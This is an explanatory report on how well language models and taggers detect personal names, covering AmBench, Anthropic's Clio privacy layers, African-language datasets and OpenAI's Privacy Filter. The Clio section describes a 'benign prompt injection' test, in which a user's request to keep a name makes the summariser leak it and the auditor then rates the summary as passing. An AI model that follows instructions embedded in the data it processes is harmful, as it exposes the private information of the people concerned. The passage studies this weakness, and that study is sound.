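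GPT-5 recognised 97% of the popular names but only 12% of those that resemble mineral names. Llama 3.1 8B, a small model, was the only one with no gap, because it did worse than the others on popular names. It also invented names that weren't in the text.

Pham and colleagues give two averages for GPT-5-mini, 0.82 and 0.86. The lower one gives the five types equal weight:

(0.98 + 0.65 + 0.97 + 0.58 + 0.93) / 5 = 0.82

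The higher average weights each type by its number of names, which is 2,061 for places, 3,605 for organisations, 5,245 for syndromes, 589 for minerals and 677 for bacteria. GPT-5-mini recognised nearly all the syndromes, which make up 43% of the names, and did worst on minerals, which make up only 5%. Neither average estimates how often the model would fail in practice, since the group sizes depend on how many syndromes and minerals have names close to a person's. The choice of average still changes which language model ranks first, from GPT-5-mini on the equal average to Llama 3.1 8B on the weighted one.

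### Wrong labels and missed names

The models sometimes gave a name the wrong label and sometimes missed it completely, which is much worse for privacy. When GPT-5-mini failed on a name that resembles an organisation, it almost always labelled it as an organisation. The models were also told to list organisations and places, so a program that deletes everything on the list would still remove Versache. Names that resemble minerals were often missing from the list, and nothing later in the process would remove them. Pham and colleagues also regard a complete miss as the more serious error.

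The breakdown of errors separates names that a model missed completely from names it labelled as something other than a person. Weighted by the number of names, GPT-5-mini failed to label 14% of the names as people but left only about 3% off its list. For GPT-4o, the figures are 31% and 16%. Flair failed to label 17% as people but missed only about 0.2% completely, because it put most of the mineral-like names it didn't recognise in a miscellaneous category. A service that deletes everything Flair marks would therefore protect these names very well, but it would also delete many other words.

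The models also labelled some names differently from one text to another. Gemini 2.5 Flash did this for at least 10% of the names in every AmBench group, even though the five texts for each type are much alike. Every detector was consistent for about 95% or more of the popular names. In a long document, one missed mention can reveal a name that was correctly redacted elsewhere, so inconsistency is a problem even for names that a model usually recognises.

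### How hard the test is for people

Human readers may not be able to tell that Bosite is a person either when the text gives no sign of it. Pham and colleagues showed 204 volunteers some of the texts, using names that the models often got wrong. The volunteers chose "person" for 97% of ordinary names like Alice, but for an average of 66% of the unusual names and only 33% of those resembling minerals. They also chose it for 40% of the names that belonged to places, companies and other things, so some of their correct answers were probably guesses.

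The researchers argue that people would at least notice that the text contains a name, whereas the models often miss it completely. This is plausible, but the survey can't confirm it, because the volunteers knew from the instructions that every text contained exactly one name.

It is reasonable for a model to treat "Singapor" as a misspelling of Singapore, since in ordinary writing it is far more often a typing error than a surname. But when that guess is wrong, all the harm falls on people with the surname. A privacy filter should usually remove a word that might be a name, because deleting the name of a country does much less damage than exposing a person. AmBench is most useful as a test of whether models remove such ambiguous words, and in 2025 many did not.

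### Prompt hints and newer models

Pham and colleagues tried to narrow the gap by changing the instruction. The first change was a hint that an unusual or stylised phrase might be a name and needed careful consideration. The second added a worked example, in which "Italys" is a woman's name and not a place. These are the weighted averages for the three models they tried:

| Model | Original instruction | With the hint | With the hint and example |
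|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 0.86 | 0.88 | 0.92 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.78 | 0.82 | 0.95 |
| gpt-oss-20B | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.87 |

The hint alone did little. The example raised Gemini 2.5 Flash's recall for mineral-like names from 0.33 to 0.83, even though the name it used, "Italys", resembles a place. However, the example closely resembles the test texts. The researchers also call both changes somewhat impractical, because a developer would have to know about the weakness beforehand. They suggest that a model could look up rare names in a database.

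The side effects of the hints are also unknown. Every unusual word in AmBench is a person's name, so a model that labels them all as people gets a perfect score. The test counts a false alarm when a model reports a name that isn't there, but it doesn't measure whether a model given the hint would label the real mineral adamite as a person, an error that would matter to a company redacting geological reports.

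Hints helped less with usernames. Pham and colleagues ran a smaller test on more than 4,000 Reddit usernames that read like ordinary phrases, such as panda-with-a-hug. GPT-5-mini recognised 37% of them, compared with 87% of the usernames of very active accounts. The hint and example raised the 37% to only 65%.

Newer models have improved scores more than hints have. The weighted average rose from 0.59 for Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro to 0.81 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. After the paper was accepted, the researchers added results for Gemini 3.0 Pro and Flash, which scored 0.92 to 0.93 with no false alarms and were almost perfect on the popular names. They conclude that the best language models may have closed the gap and that the test needs to be harder. That is a little generous, since a model that misses 7% of one group of names and almost none of another still treats them unequally. OpenAI's progress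 was less even. GPT-5 scored only 0.72, barely above GPT-4o, and the cheaper GPT-5-mini did much better than either. A service that uses an older or smaller model to save money may well still have the problem.

### Clio's four privacy steps

Anthropic wants to know what people use Claude for without having employees read the conversations. *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain et al., 2024) describes the tool Anthropic built for this. It takes a large sample of conversations, and a Claude model answers a question about each one, such as what the user was asking for. A second program groups similar answers into clusters. Claude then writes a title and a two-sentence description for each cluster, which analysts read instead of the conversations.

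The tool has four layers of privacy protection:

1. The instruction for summarising a conversation tells Claude to leave out names, locations and other personal data, and all proper nouns.
2. The tool discards any cluster that has too few conversations or too few separate accounts.
3. Claude is supposed to leave out private information again when it describes a cluster.
4. Another Claude model, the auditor, rates each description from 1 (identifies an individual) to 5 (identifies nobody), and the tool discards those rated below 3.

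Pham and colleagues noticed a discrepancy in the third layer. The instruction for describing clusters, which Tamkin and colleagues print in full, contains nothing about privacy. Claude may still leave out names at this stage because it is describing what many conversations have in common, but the published instruction doesn't require it to.

Anthropic tested the layers on 5,000 conversations. The auditor rated about 10% of the raw conversations as containing private information. The share fell to about 1.5% after the first summaries, and no cluster description was rated 3 or below. On a separate set of 1,237 examples, the auditor was 98% accurate at judging whether a text was private. Tamkin and colleagues don't break these results down by language or by kind of name. They do report how accurately the tool recovers conversation topics in 15 languages, from 0.927 for Georgian to 0.954 for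 English.

### Unusual names in Clio's summaries

Pham and colleagues had no access to Anthropic's system, so they ran the published instructions for the first and fourth layers on Claude models from October 2024 and February 2025. They gave the models invented conversations in which a user asks for help rewording one of the AmBench texts, then counted how many summaries still contained the name.

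In a second version, the user also asked the assistant to keep the name exactly as written. The request is innocent, and people with unusual names probably have more reason to make it, because software so often "corrects" their names. But a language model processes the conversation and its own instructions as one stream of text, so it can follow a request meant for the assistant as if it were one of its own instructions. The researchers call this benign prompt injection.

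| Name resembles | Number of names | Leaked, plain request | Leaked, with the request to keep the name |
|---|---|---|---|
| A place | 2,061 | 7.24% | 29.75% |
| An organisation | 3,605 | 0.00% | 0.81% |
| A syndrome | 5,245 | 0.03% | 0.09% |
| A mineral | 589 | 11.31% | 35.42% |
| A bacterium | 677 | 1.03% | 24.93% |
| Nothing (popular US names) | 200 | 7.60% | 7.58% |

With the plain request, unusual names leaked less often than popular ones, in 3.92% of summaries on average compared with 7.60%. Most of the leaked popular names, such as Austin and Virginia, are also place names. AmBench leaves out unusual names with a real second meaning, so only the popular group included names that were ambiguous in this way.

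The request to keep the name raised the average for unusual names to 18.20% but made no difference for popular ones. The summariser may classify Jennifer as a name regardless of the user's request, but rely more on the request when it can't tell whether a word is a name.

Leakage quadrupled, as Pham and colleagues say, but their average gives equal weight to each of the five types of name. If the types are weighted by the number of names, as in their overall figures for recall, leakage rises from about 1.8% to about 8.4%, which is hardly more than the rate for popular names. The results by type are more informative than either average. Leakage is serious for names that resemble places, minerals or bacteria, which are about a quarter of the total, and almost absent for the others. The ban on organisation names probably explains why names like Versache so rarely leaked, since a summariser that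 mistakes Versache for a company still has to leave it out. A mineral is not a proper noun, so the rule doesn't cover a name that the summariser mistakes for a mineral.

The auditor was less effective at catching leaks of unusual names than of popular ones. When the request caused a leak, the auditor rated the summary 1.36 on average if the name was popular and 2.28 if it was unusual. For mineral-like names the average was 3.35, which is above the pass mark.

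A name that leaks into a summary is unlikely to reach Clio's analysts if it appears in only one conversation, because they see descriptions of whole clusters, each drawn from many conversations. The experiment left out the clustering and had the auditor rate single summaries, whereas Clio's auditor rates clusters. It therefore shows that two of the four layers are weaker for some names and can fail together, but it doesn't measure how often an analyst would see anyone's name.

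### Whether the gap is unfair to any group

Pham and colleagues argue that their results raise a risk of uneven privacy protection across populations. They acknowledge that having a name one letter away from a mineral's is not a demographic category in the usual sense. AmBench doesn't record the ethnicity, nationality or language of the people who bear the names, so nobody can use it to say that one community is worse protected than another. All the names are in Latin letters, either originally or by transliteration, and all the texts are in English. (Vats and colleagues, by contrast, compared language models with other detectors in 25 languages.)

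The comparison with popular American names also does not separate the effect of resemblance from that of rarity. Adomite resembles a mineral, but it is also extremely rare, and AmBench has no group of equally rare names that resemble nothing. Models might also miss such a name in a text written to suit a mineral. For names that resemble organisations or bacteria, recall generally rose with the number of Google results for the name, so rarity probably accounts for part of the gap.

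The harm is still real for the people concerned, because someone called Canad has as strong a claim to privacy as someone called Jennifer. Protection may well differ between groups too, because names that are common in one country are rare in the English text that models mostly learn from, and any of a name's transliterated spellings might resemble an English word. Researchers could test this by sorting the names by origin. Until they do, the study is evidence only of unequal protection between individuals.

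### Anthropic's changes since the study

Anthropic doesn't appear to have published a reply to Pham and colleagues. In August 2026, two months after they presented the paper, Anthropic announced that Clio was now called Anthropic Insights and that three outside research groups, at Stanford, Oxford and the evaluation organisation METR, had used it for their own studies. Each study covered roughly 250,000 conversations, and Anthropic published the resulting clusters. A name that the privacy filters missed would therefore now reach many more people than a few analysts.

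Anthropic added some checks for this release. According to its *Appendix to "Enabling independent research on how people use Claude"* (2026), staff read every cluster title and description before sharing them, and privacy specialists at Imperial College London tried for two weeks to identify users from the results and failed. Both checks are useful, but a human reviewer may also mistake a name like Bosite for a mineral, as most of the volunteers did with such names. The appendix describes the tool's instructions as "substantially the same" as those of 2024 and doesn't mention AmBench or unusual names.

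Anthropic also plans to require many more users per cluster and to make descriptions less likely to repeat distinctive wording. It is doing so because the specialists recognised a popular open-source project from one cluster's wording, but both changes should also make it harder for a rare name to get through. Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026) report in *CLIOPATRA* that Anthropic was exploring better filtering of personal data in both conversation summaries and cluster descriptions, in response to a separate warning about the tool. That would more directly address the weakness that Pham and colleagues found.

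Anthropic still uses Clio. Its *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) reports an analysis of 250,000 conversations from a single week. Tamkin and colleagues wrote in 2024 that Anthropic planned to keep moving Clio to its latest models. If Claude has improved as much as Gemini has, the leaks may already be rarer. Anthropic has not published a test of this, but one would be easy to run because Pham and colleagues have made the names and texts they used public.

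## Recognising names in African languages

The name-detection tests described so far all used English text. Until about 2021, it was hard to measure how much worse taggers did in African languages such as Hausa, Zulu and Yorùbá, because very little text in those languages had its names marked.

### Building the labelled data

Africa has more than 2,000 languages, but few of the people who build language technology work there. *MasakhaNER* (Adelani, Abbott and colleagues, 2021) cites a count in which only five of 2,695 author affiliations at the five main language-processing conferences of 2019 were African. The existing data was also limited. WikiAnn, a collection in 282 languages, took its labels automatically from English through links between Wikipedia entries, and it had only 100 training sentences each for Amharic, Igbo, Kinyarwanda and Yorùbá. Other collections came from South African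 government documents, had fewer than 2,000 sentences, or were not public.

Volunteers from Masakhane, a community of researchers who work on African languages, set out to make better data. They took articles from local news outlets in ten languages, and native speakers marked every person, place, organisation and date. The annotators were unpaid but became co-authors, and they met in workshops to settle disagreements. The dataset has between about 900 and 3,200 sentences for each language.

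*MasakhaNER 2.0* (Adelani, Neubig and colleagues, 2022) extended the work to twenty languages, with at least 4,800 sentences in each. It dropped Amharic and added eleven languages, including Shona, Xhosa and Zulu from southern Africa. This time the annotators earned $10 an hour and marked about 200 sentences per hour. More than half of the names and other items they marked were African, so a tagger tested on this data has to recognise Nigerian politicians and Kenyan towns as well as American ones.

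### Training in one language and testing in another

Most languages still have no such data. Cross-lingual transfer is a way to get a tagger for them anyway, and it works in three steps:

1. A developer takes a multilingual model that has already learnt from unlabelled text in about 100 languages. This first stage of training is called pretraining, and it tends to give words with similar uses similar internal representations, whatever their language.
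2. The developer fine-tunes the model on sentences with marked names in one language, the source.
3. The tagger then runs on another language, the target, without having seen any labels in it. This makes it a zero-shot test.

The 2021 study illustrates the problem with a sentence about the Emir of Kano turbaning a man called Zhang. In Swahili it begins "Emir wa Kano alimvisha kilemba Zhang", and in Hausa "Sarkin Kano yayi wa Zhang". A tagger trained on Swahili may recognise Kano and Zhang in Hausa because both languages spell them the same way. The sentence also contains Nigeria, which is harder to recognise because the ten languages spell it in six ways, including Najeriya and Nàìjíríà.

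In 2022, Adelani and colleagues trained taggers on 42 languages, one at a time, and tested each on all twenty African languages. Here are the F1 scores for persons, places and organisations in seven of them:

| Target language | Trained on the target | Best other source | Trained on English |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swahili | 0.946 | 0.887 (German) | 0.879 |
| Hausa | 0.869 | 0.759 (Nigerian Pidgin) | 0.724 |
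| Yorùbá | 0.883 | 0.503 (Hausa) | 0.404 |
| Wolof | 0.852 | 0.620 (Fon) | 0.448 |
| Zulu | 0.886 | 0.821 (Xhosa) | 0.447 |
| Shona | 0.960 | 0.775 (Zulu) | 0.371 |
| Xhosa | 0.908 | 0.837 (Zulu) | 0.245 |
| Average of all twenty | 0.873 | 0.713 | 0.569 |

English was the usual source language because it had the most labelled data, but the best alternative beat it by 14 points on average, and by 59 points for Xhosa. A smaller labelled dataset sometimes worked better than a larger one. In the earlier study, Adelani and colleagues trained one tagger on about 1,900 Hausa sentences and another on 14,000 English ones. The Hausa-trained tagger averaged 0.53 across six other African languages, and the English-trained one averaged 0.37. For names of people, which matter most for privacy, the scores were 0.53 and 0.36.

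The 14-point gain somewhat overstates what a developer with no labels in the target language could achieve, because the researchers used the test results to identify the best source language. The 2022 study also tried a program that predicts the best source from features such as geographic distance and shared names. Its first choices averaged 0.642, achieving about half of the possible gain over English. For Shona it chose Swahili, which did worse than English, although Zulu would have doubled the score.

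Shared names were one of the two most useful features for the prediction. Newspapers in neighbouring countries write about the same presidents and cities, so some of the apparent transfer between languages is recognition of names from the training data. Recognising those names wouldn't help with the name of a private person.

### Unseen names, prefixes, accents and Amharic

In the 2021 study, XLM-R, a multilingual tagger trained on the target language, scored 0.79 on average, but 0.74 on items that never appeared in its training data and only 0.63 on items of four or more words. In Swahili, the score dropped from 0.88 to 0.54 on these longer items. Some of them are organisations and dates, but personal names can be this long too.

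Zulu attaches prefixes to names. Sipho becomes "uSipho" as the subject of a sentence and "kuSipho" when someone gives him something, so the capital letter falls inside the word. A redaction program that finds "Sipho" once and then searches for it as a whole word would miss both forms. Shona and Xhosa also put the capital after the prefix, and Adelani and colleagues suggest that taggers that rely on capitals transfer badly to such languages.

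Another of their experiments supports this. They trained one tagger on nine languages from the first project and tested it on languages it had no labelled data for. It scored 0.43 on Shona, 0.47 on Xhosa and 0.64 on Zulu, but about 0.80 on Chichewa and Tswana, which belong to the same Bantu group but don't have capitals after prefixes. Pretraining can't easily explain the difference, because the model's extra African pretraining text included Shona, Xhosa and Zulu but not Tswana. A direct test would change only the capitals. A tagger trained on all twenty languages scored at least 0.89 on each of the three, so the pattern can be learned.

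Accents may also make names harder to recognise. Yorùbá uses them to mark tone, so Kano is written Kánò, but many people leave them out when they type. The Yorùbá news text for the second dataset had no accents, and native speakers restored them before labelling the names. A tagger trained on this text will therefore often have to process Yorùbá with fewer accents than it was trained on.

Amharic has its own script, Fidel, which has no capital letters. In 2021, mBERT, a multilingual version of BERT, scored 0.00 on Amharic even after fine-tuning on Amharic labels. This was mainly because its pretraining text contained no Fidel, rather than because Fidel lacks capitals. XLM-R, whose pretraining text included Amharic, scored 0.71 with the same labels. That was below its average of 0.80 for the other nine languages but above its 0.64 for Wolof, which has capitals. Also, 73% of the items in the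 Amharic test were absent from the Amharic training data, compared with 33% for Hausa. Adelani and colleagues mention missing capitals as a possible obstacle to transfer, but their results don't separate that effect from the others.

### Too few labels or too little text

A tagger can fail in a language because nobody has labelled names in it or because the underlying model has seen too little of it. The Amharic results separate these causes fairly clearly, because every model had the same 1,750 labelled training sentences. Giving mBERT an Amharic vocabulary and training it further on unlabelled Amharic text raised its score from 0.00 to 0.61. The same kind of further training raised XLM-R's score from 0.71 to 0.78.

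When a model's pretraining has covered the script, labelled data seems to matter more than pretraining on the language itself. XLM-R scored 0.85 on Igbo after fine-tuning, although its pretraining text contained no Igbo. On the twenty-language data, a large version of XLM-R averaged 0.851, and additional pretraining on African languages raised this only to 0.870.

Labels are also cheap to make. Adelani and colleagues found that taggers trained on 100 sentences in the target language scored below 0.50 on average, and those trained on 500 scored above 0.75. One annotator can label 500 sentences in about two and a half hours, which costs $25 at the project's rate. That doesn't cover finding the text, training the annotators or checking their work.

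Pretraining text is harder to produce. *African Languages AI Safety Readiness Report* (Azime, Alabi and colleagues, 2026) found that African languages make up less than 0.5% of the documents in FineWeb2, a very large collection of non-English web text, while Russian alone makes up 13%. The African share is uneven, with Afrikaans and dialects of Arabic near the top. Small amounts of text can still help. Fewer than 50,000 sentences of Wolof raised mBERT's score in that language by nearly five points. Machine translation can also supply text. In *YoNER*, Falola, Alabi and colleagues (2026) added text translated from English to the pretraining data of a Yorùbá model, and its score on names rose from 0.850 to 0.867.

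### Language models and newer taggers

All the scores above except the last pair come from models at least four years old. The published results for newer large language models are surprisingly poor. *AfroBench* (Ojo, Ogundepo and colleagues, 2023), a benchmark since extended to models from 2024, tested name recognition in twenty African languages. GPT-4o scored 0.41, Gemini 1.5 Pro 0.42 and the much smaller Gemma 2 27B 0.51, while a fine-tuned tagger scored 0.85.

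Part of this difference probably comes from the output format, which required the models to write out the names with a special separator between them. Aya-101, a model built for about 100 languages, scored zero. Giving Gemma 2 five worked examples cut its score from 0.51 to 0.15, and it is hard to see how the examples could have made it know less about names.

Golde, Haller and Akbik (2026), in *What Matters When Building Universal Multilingual Named Entity Recognition Models?*, tested newer language models on MasakhaNER 2.0, along with small taggers that accept any list of types to look for. None of them had been fine-tuned on its labels. These are the F1 scores, next to each detector's average over seven multilingual tests:

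| Detector | MasakhaNER 2.0 | Average of seven tests |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.594 | 0.543 |
| GLiNER-x-base | 0.559 | 0.431 |
| OTTER | 0.542 | 0.489 |
| Qwen3 32B | 0.535 | 0.503 |
| GPT-5 | 0.388 | 0.347 |

OTTER is the researchers' own tagger, about 90 times smaller than the Gemma and Qwen models.

The best score, 0.594, is well below the 0.87 of taggers trained on the target languages and only slightly above the 0.57 achieved in 2022 by transfer from English. But every detector did better on the African data than on its seven-test average, so weakness in African languages alone doesn't explain the low scores. A detector that hasn't been trained on a dataset also hasn't learned its conventions, such as whether a title or prefix counts as part of a name. Golde and colleagues describe a Shona case in which the test penalised plausible answers for this reason.

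The size of the remaining gap therefore depends on whether a language has labels. With labels, the gap is fairly small. Falola and colleagues report 0.94 for a multilingual tagger trained and tested on English news, compared with the African average of 0.87 in 2022. Without labels, published scores have barely improved for the twenty languages as a whole. However, GPT-5 and Gemma 3 date from 2025, and current models may well do better.

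Some developers now use language models to write the missing labels. For *FiNERweb*, Golde, Haller and Akbik (2025) had GPT-4o mini and Gemma 3 mark names in 2,500 passages in each of 91 languages. A small tagger trained on the English, Swahili and Thai passages scored 0.77 on Swahili news and 0.66 on English news. However, the 91 languages include at most three of the twenty in MasakhaNER 2.0, because the researchers chose only languages in XLM-R's pretraining text. The model used to check the labels also gave the Amharic ones some of its lowest scores for correctness.

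OTTER, which learnt from these labels, also has the problem of a shared threshold. It uses 0.30 for every language, for lack of labelled data in each one. In preliminary tests, taggers of this kind worked best at 0.45 to 0.60 in languages with Latin script, but at 0.25 to 0.30 in Chinese and Japanese.

### From news articles to private chats

A newspaper usually introduces people by their full names and titles, and many of them are famous. In a chat, someone may just write "Àṣàké, let's go for a walk." The closest evidence on the difference comes from Falola and colleagues, who marked names in five other kinds of Yorùbá text. They trained taggers on the MasakhaNER 2.0 news and tested them on everything. These are the F1 scores for the tagger with the best average, a version of XLM-R adapted to African languages, and for mBERT:

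| Yorùbá text | Adapted XLM-R | mBERT |
|---|---|---|
| News | 0.880 | 0.843 |
| Wikipedia | 0.779 | 0.701 |
| Bible | 0.772 | 0.619 |
| Radio | 0.705 | 0.761 |
| Blogs and forums | 0.591 | 0.434 |
| Film dialogue | 0.507 | 0.257 |

The two taggers are less than four points apart on news but 25 points apart on film dialogue. A company that chose by news scores might reasonably pick the smaller tagger, which would protect its users' conversations much less well.

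The drop may partly reflect exact matching, because the annotators of the film dialogue mostly agreed on which words belonged to names but often disagreed on where a name began or ended. More varied training, with 200 sentences from each of the five kinds of text, raised the score for blogs to 0.76, but the score for films reached only 0.54. Three of the four films also mix languages, as many chats do. But film scripts are not private messages, and Falola and colleagues tested no large language models, which may cope better with informal writing.

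A low F1 score on news text suggests that a tagger will also do badly on private chats, since one that misses names in edited text is unlikely to find them in hurried messages. A high score is much weaker evidence of protection. The score also doesn't show what share of people are exposed, because F1 counts places, organisations, false alarms and wrong labels on names that a redaction program might still remove. Missing a president's name in a news test harms nobody's privacy, but a friend or patient mentioned in a chat has more to lose, and their name is less likely to have appeared in any training text. To learn how many such names its filter misses, a service would need native speakers to mark the names in a sample of real conversations, which means letting them read what the filter is supposed to hide.

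## OpenAI's Privacy Filter across languages and scripts

OpenAI's Privacy Filter is a tagger for kinds of private text that news datasets leave out, such as chats, emails and support transcripts. OpenAI has published the filter's recall in 19 languages, and Uppala (2026), in *OpenAI Privacy Filter*, tested it on 32 public datasets. Both found that it works much worse in some languages than in others. Uppala advises against using it on text in non-Latin scripts, but the evidence that script causes the poor performance is weak.

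### How the filter labels a sentence

The filter looks for eight kinds of personal data: names, addresses, email addresses, phone numbers, web addresses, dates, account numbers, and secrets such as passwords. Most categories cover only private information. OpenAI limits the name category to the names and usernames of private people, and the date category to dates that identify a private person, such as a date of birth.

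Like other language models, the filter processes text as tokens, which are whole words or pieces of words. It assigns one label to each token. The label O (outside) means the token isn't personal data. Each of the eight categories has four labels: B for the first token of a span, I for a token inside it, E for the last token, and S for a span of a single token. That makes 1 + 8 × 4 = 33 labels.

Suppose that every word in "Ask Amina Yusuf Bello or Sani" is one token. The correct labels are:

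| Ask | Amina | Yusuf | Bello | or | Sani |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| O | B-person | I-person | E-person | O | S-person |

The model computes a score for all 33 labels at every token. Taking the likeliest label for each token separately can produce nonsense. Consider the shorter name "Amina Bello", with probabilities of 0.6 for B, 0.3 for S and 0.1 for O at "Amina", and 0.5 for O, 0.4 for E and 0.1 for S at "Bello". The likeliest labels are B and then O, which would begin a name and never end it. The filter therefore compares whole sequences and allows only legal ones. The three most probable are:

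- B, E (a name of two words): 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24
- S, O (only "Amina" is a name): 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.15
- O, O (no name): 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.05

The first sequence wins, and the filter removes the whole name.

This step, called decoding, can also cause the filter to miss a name. In a language that the model handles less well, the probabilities might be 0.40 for B, 0.35 for O and 0.25 for S at "Amina", and 0.7 for O, 0.2 for E and 0.1 for S at "Bello". B is still the most likely label for "Amina", but the sequence O, O has a probability of 0.245, compared with 0.08 for B, E, so both words stay in the text.

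A long document has too many possible label sequences to list, so the filter uses the Viterbi algorithm, which goes through the text token by token and keeps only the best legal sequence ending in each label. OpenAI's version also has adjustable bonuses and penalties for starting, continuing and ending a span. In the second example, a large enough bonus on the step from B to E would make the filter remove "Amina Bello", but would also cause more false alarms elsewhere. A bonus for starting a span would remove only "Amina", because it would help the sequence S, O (probability 0.175) as much as B, E. A service could use different settings for different languages, but how much that would help is unknown, because OpenAI gives only one pair of precision and recall figures for each language in each test.

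The labels also depend on context. In each of the model's eight layers, a token can draw on the 128 tokens before it and the 128 after it. Information from further away can reach it through successive layers, but not reliably. In one of OpenAI's tests, a user announces that "marigold" will stand for an electricity account number and gives the number much later in the conversation. The filter missed more of these identifiers as the distance between the announcement and the number grew.

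### OpenAI's results by language

In the model card, OpenAI warns that performance "may drop on non-English text, non-Latin scripts, or naming patterns" that differ from the training data. It lists regional naming conventions, initials and names with many honorifics among the things the filter may miss. A shorter description by OpenAI, which the hosting company FriendliAI reproduces on its *privacy filter* page, gives the model's language as "Primarily English" and also warns about the naming patterns of protected groups.

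The filter did well on PII-Masking-300k, a public collection of synthetic texts in six European languages. Recall ranged from 0.937 in Dutch to 0.969 in French, with English at 0.965. OpenAI's announcement gives a higher recall, 0.98, apparently because it is measured by token, while the figures for each language are measured by whole span. Consistent with this, the average F1 of the six languages equals the overall F1 for spans, 0.926. By the stricter span measure, the filter missed 3.5% of identifiers in English and 6.3% in Dutch.

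To test other languages, OpenAI had its GPT models write texts of roughly the same kind in 13 of them. It also made a set of simple examples in which a cue comes just before the identifier, such as "This is my home landline number:" followed by the number. These are the results for recall:

| Language | Usual script | Synthetic texts | Cue before the identifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | Latin | – | 0.956 |
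| Portuguese | Latin | 0.931 | 0.760 |
| Mandarin | Chinese | 0.921 | 0.786 |
| Indonesian | Latin | 0.897 | 0.718 |
| Russian | Cyrillic | 0.890 | 0.793 |
| Hindi | Devanagari | 0.889 | 0.790 |
| Korean | Hangul | 0.887 | 0.821 |
| Turkish | Latin | 0.883 | 0.715 |
| Urdu | Arabic | 0.877 | 0.759 |
| Bengali | Bengali | 0.875 | 0.741 |
| Japanese | Japanese | 0.866 | 0.758 |
| Arabic | Arabic | 0.856 | 0.719 |
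| Western Punjabi | Arabic | 0.853 | – |
| Hausa | Latin | 0.801 | – |

On the synthetic texts, Hausa, which is normally written in Latin letters, had the lowest recall, and Mandarin had the second highest. The four Latin-script languages averaged 0.878 and the nine others 0.879. In the test with cues, Latin-script languages other than English averaged 0.731 and non-Latin-script languages 0.771. OpenAI's results therefore support its warning about non-English text much better than its warning about non-Latin scripts.

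The figures for Hausa may partly reflect the quality of the test. Precision was also lowest in Hausa, at 0.720, and a model that is weak in the language may write unnatural test sentences or mark the wrong words. OpenAI found about 10,000 unmarked identifiers when it checked PII-Masking-300k, but it describes no similar check of its own multilingual texts.

The English figure in the table is doubtful too. Elsewhere in the card, OpenAI reports a lower overall recall, 0.863, for what appears to be the same test, with 1,181 English examples and the cue first. The lower figure fits the results by category better, since the average of all eight categories is 0.86. Recall was at least 0.99 for names, email addresses and account numbers, but 0.708 for secrets and 0.414 for addresses. OpenAI published a new version of the card in August 2026 that still contains both figures and doesn't explain the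 difference.

The filter missed identifiers 4 to 6.5 times as often in the other languages as in English if English recall was 0.956, but only 1.3 to 2.1 times as often if it was 0.863. OpenAI may have produced the higher figure with a different scoring method that it also used for the other languages. If so, the higher figure is the right one for the comparison.

OpenAI breaks down the results by category only for English, so readers can't tell how many of the misses in other languages were names. Email addresses look much the same everywhere, so a filter could have a respectable overall recall in a language by finding emails and account numbers while missing many names.

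### Five identifiers in one document

One missed name or address can be enough to identify someone, so the chance that a document comes out completely clean is often more important than recall. Suppose that a document contains five identifiers and the filter catches each with probability r, independently of the others. It catches all five with probability r⁵:

- Portuguese: 0.931⁵ = 0.70
- Hausa: 0.801⁵ = 0.33

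The filter would miss some personal information in 30% of the Portuguese documents and 67% of the Hausa ones. A 13-percentage-point difference in recall thus becomes a 37-point difference in the share of documents with nothing missed.

Real misses probably aren't independent. A document with unusual names or a confusing layout will tend to cause several misses, and when misses cluster, the same number of them affects fewer documents. At the extreme, the filter would catch everything in some documents and nothing in the rest, and the share of clean documents would equal recall, at 93% and 80%. If OpenAI's test represents the documents a service handles, the true share of clean Hausa documents is therefore probably between 33% and 80%.

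The kinds of identifier in a document also matter. An English document might contain one name, address, email address, phone number and account number, each after a clear cue. Given OpenAI's recall for each category and the same assumption of independence, the filter would catch all five only 38% of the time, almost entirely because it misses so many addresses.

*Algorithm Validation as a Policy Audit* (2026) tests software that removes names from real criminal case files, so that prosecutors can decide whether to charge someone without learning the person's race. Privacy Filter missed at least one name in 66.6% of the cases. Even a recall of 0.95 would give the same result if every file mentioned about 21 names and misses were independent. The researchers compared the filter with their own tool, which they had improved using some of the same files, but this affects their tool's score, not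 the filter's.

### Wikipedia sentences in twelve languages

Uppala's datasets cover 14 languages and range from customer support to medical questions. The results that seem to show a failure in non-Latin scripts come from one of them, MultiCoNER v2, a large collection of short Wikipedia sentences in 12 languages. Uppala kept only the names of people and ran the filter without any fine-tuning. Here are its F1 scores, with the number of tokens per word where Uppala measured it:

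| Language | F1 | Tokens per word | Machine-translated from English |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0.40 | 1.40 | No |
| German | 0.32 | – | Yes |
| Hindi | 0.27 | 1.94 | Yes |
| French | 0.25 | – | No |
| Swedish | 0.20 | – | No |
| Spanish | 0.20 | – | No |
| Bengali | 0.20 | 2.42 | Yes |
| Chinese | 0.14 | 1.46 | Yes |
| Portuguese | 0.07 | – | No |
| Italian | 0.05 | – | No |
| Farsi | 0.04 | 1.65 | No |
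| Ukrainian | 0.03 | 2.16 | No |

The seven Latin-script languages average 0.21, about five times Farsi's score and eight times Ukrainian's. Uppala concludes that performance collapses in Arabic and Cyrillic script.

However, Hindi scored higher than five of the seven languages with Latin script, and Italian scored barely higher than Farsi. Only one language represents each non-Latin script, so a problem with Ukrainian would look the same as a problem with Cyrillic. In OpenAI's tests, the filter found 89% of identifiers in Russian, which uses Cyrillic, and 88% in Urdu, whose alphabet is closely related to Farsi's. Those tests also included emails and numbers, so they don't show how well the filter finds names alone, but they make a general failure to read either script very unlikely.

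The way MultiCoNER was built makes the comparison harder still. In *MultiCoNER v2*, Fetahu, Chen and colleagues (2023) took most of the sentences from each language's own Wikipedia but machine-translated the German, Hindi, Bengali and Chinese ones from English. The filter averaged 0.23 in these four languages and 0.12 in the other seven non-English languages. Translated English may suit a filter that was trained mainly on English, whatever the script. This could explain part of Hindi's good result and part of the apparent difference between Hindi and Farsi.

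The test sentences are also in lower case and without punctuation, to make names harder to find (Fetahu, Kar and colleagues, 2023, *SemEval-2023 Task 2*). Using only lower case removes a useful clue in Latin and Cyrillic script but doesn't affect Hindi, Bengali, Chinese or Farsi, which have no capital letters. The test may therefore understate the advantage that languages with Latin script have in ordinary writing.

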